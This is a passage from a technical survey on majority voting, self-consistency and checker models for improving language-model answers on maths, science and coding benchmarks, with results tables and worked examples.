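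The share of questions with at least one correct sample keeps rising as more samples are drawn, because even one correct sample in 10,000 is enough to count. Majority voting stops improving much sooner, because the most probable answer is usually clear by about 100 samples and a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common.

An external check can pick out a correct answer even when the model rarely produces one. On SWE-bench Lite, where the projects' own tests judged each repair, the same group found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. Some of those repairs may be wrong despite passing the tests, and 11.3% of the tasks had tests that sometimes gave different results for the same code.

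The rare correct answers mostly came from sound reasoning, not lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer to a GSM8K problem and found over 90% of them sound. This held even for problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its samples. The reasoning therefore contains evidence about which answer is right, but a majority vote doesn't use it because it counts only final answers.

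### Voting on 198 graduate-level science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how many questions a model is less likely to get right when it votes. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models answered every question 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single sample was right with the chance that a majority vote of 64 samples was right.

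Bahuguna first studied 47 of the questions, then predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results for all 198.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
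| Average accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains tend to be larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers six out of ten questions correctly 15% of the time, and gives a particular wrong answer to each more often. It answers the other four correctly 60% of the time. A single sample is right 33% of the time on average. Voting over many samples lowers accuracy by about 15 points on each of the six questions and raises it by about 40 points on each of the four, which brings the average to about 40%.

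The largest losses and gains fit the same arithmetic. If a wrong option gets more votes than the correct one, the correct one has less than half the votes, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. If the correct option leads among four, it has more than a quarter of the votes, so voting can raise accuracy by at most 75 points.

The figures of 56.6% and 65.7% are less alarming than they sound, because they count every loss, including a fall from 2% to zero. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting lowered accuracy on almost all of those where at least one sample was right. The share of questions harmed therefore largely reflects how hard the benchmark is for the model. Voting is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most right answers from these two models and can spare the extra computation.

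The losses matter more if they are predictable. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, which gave accuracies of 48.6% and 44.0%. Part of that improvement came from choosing and scoring with the same samples. Allowing for this, Bahuguna estimates the possible gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

### Why agreement did not identify the good votes

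Without an answer key, agreement among samples is an obvious way to choose which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took the vote of 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting on every question. The rule used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, but it did not avoid the harmful votes.

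| Share of samples that agreed | Qwen2.5-7B vote correct | Llama-3-8B vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the vote was wrong almost half the time. For Llama, accuracy did not increase with agreement.

Agreement measures how strongly a model favours one answer. On a question with a tempting wrong option, the model may favour that option as strongly as it favours correct answers to other questions. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, so this probably happens often. However, Bahuguna considers the failure unexplained, because general overconfidence would not predict that Llama is least accurate where its samples agree most.

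Lucky guesses may account for part of it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. With four options, Llama's accuracy of 27.3% would mean it knows about 3% of the answers, and Qwen's 34.2% would mean about 12%. No signal from a model's own outputs can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so agreement could help identify only the few answers the models knew.

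Bahuguna also examined how confident Qwen was when it wrote its answer letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically gave its chosen letter at least 780 million times the probability of any other option. The reasoning had apparently settled the answer by then. Among samples for the same question, this confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Where agreement is more informative

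Agreement among sampled answers is a better sign of correctness on easier questions. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that it tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but also warns that 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being correct.

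Althoubi measured how often a right answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation. Two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off, scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, eight model settings scored between 0.61 and 0.80, and more accurate models tended to score higher. Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of the questions correctly, scored 0.61, and Qwen3-32B, which answered 69.5% correctly, scored 0.77.

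Agreement among a stronger model's answers is not always more informative, though. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows how often a majority answer on GPQA was wrong despite at least 80% agreement.

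| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct answer | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than the smaller mini model's but were no more accurate, so agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Asking the mini model to reason first made its agreement stronger evidence. In a test of Claude models on 48 questions, the error rate at this level of agreement was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. With so few questions, the difference could be partly due to chance.

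Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions reflects the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the majority answer stayed the same in all three orders on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy precaution, because a bias toward one position then no longer produces agreement on one answer.

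Models from different companies also share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions that both got wrong. Ding calculated an expected match rate of 38%, allowing for each model's preference for certain letters. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer key. Brown and colleagues found such an error in GSM8K, on the only problem where Llama-3-70B never gave the listed answer in 10,000 samples.

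Even models that are usually right repeat many of their mistakes. Bahuguna cites work on financial questions in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% correctly. Of their wrong answers, 60% were at least 80% consistent across reworded versions of the question. Accepting only consistent answers would therefore raise accuracy from 90% to only about 94%, even if every right answer were consistent.

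### What voting adds to reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering already correct some of the mistakes that voting was meant to remove. They are hard to compare with other models because they usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. The table gives the MATH-500 results, with the cost of eight samples calculated as eight times the average cost of one.

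| Model and mode | One sample correct | Vote of eight correct | Tokens for one sample | Tokens for eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 5,251 | 42,008 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 878 | 7,024 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 4,376 | 35,008 |

For both model sizes, one answer with reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote over eight answers without it, and used fewer tokens. Voting still helped with reasoning on, but used many extra tokens. For Qwen3-8B, it produced eight more right answers across the 500 problems, using about 2.3 million extra tokens per additional right answer, compared with about 170,000 with reasoning off.

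Reasoning models gained less on MATH-500 because they make fewer errors there for a vote to correct. Across eight model settings, four with reasoning and four without, voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On harder questions, voting helped the reasoning models more, raising their accuracy by 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 4.7 and 3.5 for the others.

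Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, so a wrong answer can collect more votes. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same problem matched was 30% with reasoning off and 49% with it on. The chance rose for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% averaged over the same comparisons. Althoubi suggests that agreement failed in Bahuguna's study because reasoning makes errors more alike. That can be only part of the explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models was trained as a reasoning model.

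Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had even less room to improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that the model scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one. Loo calls the extra spending wasteful, and for most uses it probably is, but it cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, which may be worth the money if a mistake is expensive.

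With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to noise from the additional samples, but a second model chose the final answer, so it may have caused the drop instead of the voting. Such a small change on 250 questions could also be chance. Bahuguna also describes work by Chen and colleagues showing that the accuracy of a true majority vote can rise and then fall on a mixture of questions, because the vote soon settles on the right answer to easy questions but takes longer to settle on a wrong answer to hard ones.

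Majority voting over very few answers can also fail to improve accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that voting over three answers lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points while roughly tripling the cost.

Giving more weight to confident samples does not seem to help. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's answers by the probability the model gave each output, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighting on eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighting seldom changed the answer, and when the two votes disagreed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

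Voting only on selected questions could do better in principle. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that small models voting only where it helped would get 9% to 74% more right answers than with a vote of five on every question, using 23% to 30% of the computation. But the calculation uses the answer key to decide when to vote, so it is an upper limit on what selective voting could achieve.

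Stopping as soon as the samples reach a consensus can at least reduce the cost. In Ding's data, it cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8. The error rate stayed at 60.3%, because stopping early on a shared mistake gives the same wrong answer.

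## When a program or a second model should overrule the vote

When most of a model's samples contain the same mistake, the correction has to come from outside the vote, such as from a program that calculates the answer or a second model that reads the competing solutions. These checks can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so their value depends on how often they fix mistakes and how often they introduce them.

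### Rescues and regressions

An override replaces the majority vote with another answer. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer right, and a regression if it turns a right answer wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count the two separately. With R rescues and D regressions over N questions, accuracy changes by

(R − D) / N.

Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another don't change accuracy. A method that corrects ten wrong answers and makes eight correct answers wrong has the same effect on accuracy as one that corrects two and makes none wrong, but it introduces eight new errors.

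A checker can pick the right answer more often than chance and still lower accuracy. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan disaster-response work as a series of calls to tools, such as ones for mapping floods and assessing damage. They took the most frequent plan as the vote, then let a model that had the tools' specifications overrule it. In 181 cases the vote was wrong but a correct plan was among the three most frequent. The checker picked the correct plan in 90 of these, compared with about 66 for a random choice. But it also overturned 175 of the 1,141 correct votes. The net loss of 85 cases lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points over nine sets of 183 tasks. Correct votes outnumbered the 181 fixable errors by about six to one, so overturning 15% of them outweighed fixing half of the errors. Letting the checker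 overrule only narrow votes removed most of the harm, but even the best cut-off, chosen after seeing the results, gained only four cases.

### Programs, more reasoning and helper models

Ma and Zhang compared three sources of new answers on 150 competition mathematics problems, 30 from each of five recent contests. They used the open reasoning models R1-8B (an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For each model and problem, they ran three votes of 16 samples each, giving 1,350 cases in total.

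The vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would have reached only 87.7%. A method has to produce new answers to exceed that limit.

Each method used eight further attempts at the problem. In the first, the same model reasoned again. In the second, it wrote programs to calculate the answer, and Ma and Zhang ran them. In the third, one of the other two models, the helper, reasoned instead. The new answer replaced the vote only if at least a set number of the eight attempts agreed on it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the helper results averaged over three pairs of models.

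| Agreement required | Same model reasons again | Programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 | +8.59 | −1.19 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 | +5.03 | −0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.52 | +3.19 | +0.22 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.70 | +0.30 | +0.52 |

Overruling the vote when at least five of eight programs agreed produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six lowered the rescues only to 2.59 and removed every regression. At that threshold, 35 of about 53 overrides were rescues, and the other overrides replaced one wrong answer with another. The true regression rate is probably not zero, because many of these cases involved the same problems and programs. When all eight programs had to agree, the overrides came from only eight different problems.

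More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time, and in 60% of cases no answer reached five. Programs repeated the wrong answer only 11% of the time. Their main weakness was that many produced no usable output, which alone prevented an override for 40% of the wrong votes under the six-of-eight rule.

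Requiring more attempts to agree did not always make an override more trustworthy. With the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven attempts had to agree, but only 54% were when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from only five problems, so this difference may be chance. A stricter rule reduces regressions, but this can happen simply because it changes fewer answers.

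### What running a program establishes

A program that calculates an answer is only a partial external check. The computer does the arithmetic reliably, but the model has to translate the problem into code, and the code can run successfully even if that translation is wrong.

Relying on agreement among programs is also a form of voting, so a mistake that most of them share can decide the result. Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 8. The answer is 125. In Python, "range(1, 1000)" stops at 999, so a program that counts over that range runs without an error but misses 1,000 and prints 124. If six of eight programs contain this mistake, the rule above replaces a correct vote of 125 with 124.

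Some programs check even less because they only print an answer that the model has already worked out in its reasoning. Ma and Zhang told the models to calculate by methods such as exhaustive search or exact arithmetic, and discarded programs that only printed a fixed value.

To test whether running the code mattered, they also compared running a set of programs with asking gpt-oss-20b to predict what the same programs would print. Running them led to 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. The overrides came from only five problems, but the result suggests that the gain did not come merely from restating the problem as code.

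The benefit is clearest in arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to check sums of several three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell as the sums grew longer, but writing and running code prevented most of that fall. In their full method, the model writes the code, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output and gives a verdict. The model can still make mistakes in the first and last steps.

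### A stronger checker and a self-check

A second model can judge the answers already in the sample instead of producing new ones. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, using small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. About half had been altered by one change, which often made the obvious method fail.

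1. The small model answers the problem four times. If all the answers agree, the procedure accepts them without a check.
2. If they differ, a checker sees one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. For each solution, it quotes the facts used from the problem, lists the conditions that the method needs, and says whether the solution is sound.
3. If only one answer is sound, it wins. If several are, the one with the most votes wins. If none is, the majority vote stands.

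The checker was either the small model itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. Everything else stayed the same. The table also shows a version in which gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely instead of filling in the form.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
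| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free reasoning | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct answer among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The structured check by gpt-oss-120b gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over the vote, with 148 rescues and four regressions in total. When the small models checked themselves with the same prompt, they lost 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, though the JEEBench loss could be due to chance. In one altered problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed the lawn after the first four. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

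One concern is that altered problems entered the set only if gpt-oss-120b solved them correctly. On the unaltered problems alone, its structured check still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

Universal Self-Consistency puts all of a model's samples in one prompt and has the model choose the one most consistent with the others. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues designed it for answers that a program cannot easily group (*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, 2023). For example, when several answers are lists of names and no two lists match, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others. With eight samples, the method nearly matched an ordinary vote on mathematics, scoring 90.2% against 90.4% on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L. With 16 samples, its GSM8K accuracy fell, possibly because models count imperfectly and handle long prompts less well.

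The method replaces the counting step of a vote but relies on the same sampled answers. If those answers share an error, a model that follows the instruction to choose the most consistent answer will choose the error. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, the method corrected 19 wrong votes and overturned nine correct ones on GSM8K. The corresponding counts were 34 and 30 on MATH-500, and 32 and 47 on JEEBench. None of these differences from the vote was statistically significant.

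### How strong the evidence has to be

The vote is also evidence, so a checker's verdict has to be strong enough to outweigh it. Agrawal and colleagues express this as a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (a/f in the acceptance formula).

Judging by the votes alone, let the leading answer be correct with probability p, and a challenger with probability q. Their odds of being correct are p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q). If the checker accepts the challenger, that multiplies the challenger's odds by a/f. The condition for an override is that the new odds exceed those of the leading answer, which means

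a/f > [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

On the GSM8K problems used to develop the method, answers with one of the four votes were correct 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three votes 77.8%. These rates correspond to odds of about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5. Overturning a 3–1 vote requires a ratio above 32.4, and choosing a one-vote answer in a 2–1–1 split requires one above 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

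| Checker on GSM8K | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | a/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model itself | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 |

The small model's verdict could therefore justify breaking a tie but not overturning any lead.

The condition is stricter than necessary. At the rates above, out of 1,000 votes that split 3–1, the leading answer is right in 778, the challenger in 97 and neither in 125. Overriding the vote whenever gpt-oss-120b accepts the challenger corrects about 84 wrong votes (86.7% of 97) and overturns about 14 right ones (1.8% of 778). With the small model as checker, it corrects 55 wrong votes and overturns 284 right ones. Gains and losses are equal when 97a = 778f, so overriding a 3–1 vote raises accuracy once a/f exceeds about 8. The published condition requires a ratio of 32.4 because it raises the challenger's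 odds without lowering those of the leading answer, although at most one of them can be right.

This may help explain why all five of gpt-oss-120b's overrides of 3–1 votes on MATH-500 were rescues, even though its ratio was 11.8, well below the 27.9 that the published condition required for such a vote.

A high ratio makes overrides safe, but the checker also has to accept enough correct answers to be useful. On JEEBench, the structured check had a ratio of 48.9 but accepted only 25.0% of the correct answers, so it left the vote in place in 109 of the 138 cases where a rescue was possible. Free reasoning by the same model made 98 rescues there and no regressions. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why the structured check accepted answers so much less often on harder problems.

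### Checkers on close votes

The calculation above also assumes that a checker is equally reliable on every kind of vote. Shu (2026) tested this in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* by replacing one of a model's seven votes with a vote from another model. Each vote counted only as right or wrong, so the replacement could change the outcome only when the count was 4–3.

In a test on hard MATH-500 problems, GPT-4o-mini answered each problem seven times, and when the vote was close, an answer from the more accurate DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced the winning one. This raised accuracy on the close votes by 24.2 points. Only 59 of the 570 votes were close, so overall accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy on the close votes fell by 11.2 points.

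A third test used programming problems. The replacement model, GPT-4.1 mini, was right 87% of the time overall, about as often as the model that supplied the seven votes. On the close votes it was right only 36% of the time, and using its answers instead of the vote lowered accuracy there by 24.5 points. The test had only 14 close votes, on nine problems, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But close votes tend to occur on problems that are hard for other models too, so a checker's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

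Shu's procedure is a diagnostic test because it needs the answer key to mark each vote right or wrong. When Shu counted votes for the actual answers instead, the loss from the weaker model shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the benefit from the stronger model remained.

### Voting across different models

If one model's samples tend to share mistakes, the votes can come from different models instead. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Mixing families therefore reduces shared errors but leaves many of them.

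Liu's panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The table compares the panel's vote, in which each model gave one answer, to votes over 12 samples from Qwen3-235B alone or DeepSeek-V3.2 alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B, vote of 12 | DeepSeek-V3.2, vote of 12 | Four models, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
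| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 28.8% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |

The panel beat both on five of the six benchmarks while using a third as many answers. Its lead over the better of the two was often small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. Liu also acknowledges that a panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

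A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that a vote of twelve models on 3,076 medical questions scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best panel of four scored 89.4%, but finding it required knowing the results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

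It is difficult to choose a panel of models that are both accurate and independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. A weaker model may make different errors, but it also makes more of them. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found this trade-off in systems where a model combines several draft answers into one. Drafts from the best model alone often gave better results than drafts from a mixture of models.

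Diversity helps only a little when accuracy is held equal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models chosen for diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The difference on MMLU-Pro was about 0.9 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers.

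### Using the stronger model alone

If a second model is good enough to correct the first, it may be simpler to ask the second model for the answer. Ma and Zhang tested this by comparing each combination with a vote among the helper's eight answers alone. The table uses the five-of-eight rule, under which the more accurate helpers added the most.

| First model and helper | First model alone, 16 answers | Combined, 24 answers | Helper alone, 8 answers |
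|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| R1-8B and Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

R1-8B gained up to 14 points from a helper, but the helper alone scored at least as high with a third as many answers. Only the last pair, whose members were closer in ability, scored higher together than the helper did alone, and that 2-point difference could be due to chance.

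Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the problems by itself. It would probably have done much better alone than the small models did with its help. On the unaltered MATH-500 problems, the best result with gpt-oss-120b as checker was 67.4%. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the models being checked, scored 94.8% on the full set with reasoning on and a single answer. It is also unclear whether checking saves compute. On GSM8K, one structured check used about 4,000 tokens, while the small model used about 2,400 for all four answers.

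A second model can still help decide which answers to trust. On MATH-500, all four of Liu's models agreed on 85% of the problems, and their answer was right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% of the questions and were right on 77% of those.

Agreement can also reduce the number of calls a panel needs. Liu asked two models first and called the other two only if the first pair disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA, instead of four.

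## Voting on what programs do when no trusted tests exist

Two correct programs for the same task may not have a line in common, so counting identical programs seldom produces a winner. Their outputs should still match, so a computer can run the programs on the same inputs and take the vote on their outputs, even if nobody knows the correct outputs. This method uses an external tool to find out what each program does but relies on agreement to decide which program is right.

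### Scoring programs by their outputs

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call this method functional majority voting.

1. Sample N programs from the model.
2. Run each program on the same K inputs. Discard any program that crashes, runs out of time or gives badly formatted output on even one of them.
3. For each remaining program and each input, count how many other programs give the same output. Add up the counts over all the inputs. The program with the highest total wins.

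If o(i, k) is the output of program i on input k, the score of program i is

S(i) = the number of pairs (j, k) with j ≠ i and o(j, k) = o(i, k).

Two programs that match on nine inputs and differ on a tenth still add nine points to each other's scores. A stricter variant clusters programs together only if they match on every input, then picks one from the largest cluster.

Suppose five programs are meant to compute the median of a list. When a list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two, so the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5. Programs A, B and C wrongly return the larger of the two middle values, while D and E average them.

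| Input | Output of A, B and C | Output of D and E |
|---|---|---|
| [7] | 7 | 7 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 3 | 2.5 |
| Score of each program | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

The vote picks one of the three faulty programs, and so does clustering, by three programs to two. A single trusted test, which checks that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5, reverses the result because A, B and C fail it.

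The choice of inputs matters too. Without the third list, all five programs would tie. An input that breaks the rules of the task can also distort the vote. For example, an empty list has no median. If four of the programs crash on it and the fifth returns 0, step 2 discards the four and the fifth wins, whatever it does on other lists.

### How well these votes choose

Launer and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A single program was correct 30.8% of the time, and a vote among 64 programs was correct 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so the vote achieved more than half of the possible gain. But the programs ran on the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs, and for a new task somebody would have to write those inputs first.

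*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) examined when the vote fails, using Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench problems that it solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Functional majority voting did well when the correct programs formed the largest cluster. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they formed the second largest, and it could not select them when they ranked third or lower. Voting on mathematical answers likewise depends on the correct answer being the most common.

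In the clustering variant from *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026), the model first describes ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then writes five examples of each. Programs with the same results on all 50 inputs form a cluster, and an error counts as a result. The method returns the shortest program from the largest error-free cluster, or from the largest cluster overall if every cluster has errors. It could therefore still choose a lone program that returns 0 for an empty list when all the others raise an error.

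Jiang and colleagues tested three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval with its enlarged test suite and the similar MBPP+, with 50 programs per problem. In these 18 comparisons, the best vote on program behaviour beat a stricter vote by 19 to 52 percentage points. The stricter vote discarded every program that raised an error on any input. Some of the inputs the model generated broke the task's rules and made correct programs crash, and for some problems the stricter vote discarded every program.

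That gap mostly measures the harm done by discarding programs. A more useful baseline is to take the first program with valid syntax, without a vote. Semantic Voting scored between 1.9 points below and 1.8 points above that baseline. These problems are easy for the models, and the largest cluster typically held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, so a vote had little to correct. The ten-point gain that Launer and colleagues found came from a weaker model on harder problems.

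Improving the inputs made more difference than improving how votes were counted. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval with the same 100 programs per problem.

| Source of the inputs | Correct with Semantic Voting |
|---|---|
| Model describes kinds of input first | 97.2% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random values of the right type | 89.4% |
| Examples in the problem description | 86.6% |

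For any one source of inputs, three ways of counting agreement differed by at most 1.4 points. One was nearly the same as functional majority voting, but it also counted two programs with the same type of error as agreeing. The number of inputs mattered less than their variety. In a separate test, five inputs gave 95.1%, 30 gave 97.0%, and more than 30 gave no further improvement.

Across the 18 comparisons, Semantic Voting passed over an available correct program 119 times. These errors involved only 52 problems, and 34 of those problems led to errors in at least two comparisons. In 88 of the 119 cases, the program the model wrote with random sampling switched off was correct.

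### Tests written by the same model

A model can also write the expected outputs. In *CodeT* (2022), an early system of this kind, the model separately writes programs and tests for the same problem. The system groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and prefers groups that contain many programs and pass many tests. When *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT for comparison, the model wrote up to 500 tests per HumanEval problem.

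In the median example, tests that expect 2.5 could let D and E beat the larger group, while tests that expect 3 would confirm the mistake. CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs seldom pass the same tests by chance. If the model tends to get medians wrong, its programs and tests may violate both assumptions.

In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often self-written tests are right, using two older open models on four sets of contest problems. Each selection method in the table chose from 16 programs.

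| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written tests that were correct | 14.6% | 32.4% |
| Single program correct | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Program that passed the most self-written tests | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| CodeT | 22.9% | 34.3% |
| CoSPlay | 33.2% | 42.0% |

With the smaller model, a correct program would fail about 85% of the tests. Choosing the program that passed the most tests still helped somewhat, and CodeT added about one more point.

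CoSPlay, Hu and colleagues' system, tries to improve the tests and the programs together. The model lists ways a solution might fail and writes test inputs aimed at them. It then works out the expected output for each input four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. In up to five further rounds, the system replaces programs that fail every test and rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, since that test may share a mistake with the programs that pass it. The model also repairs programs that fail a widely passed test.

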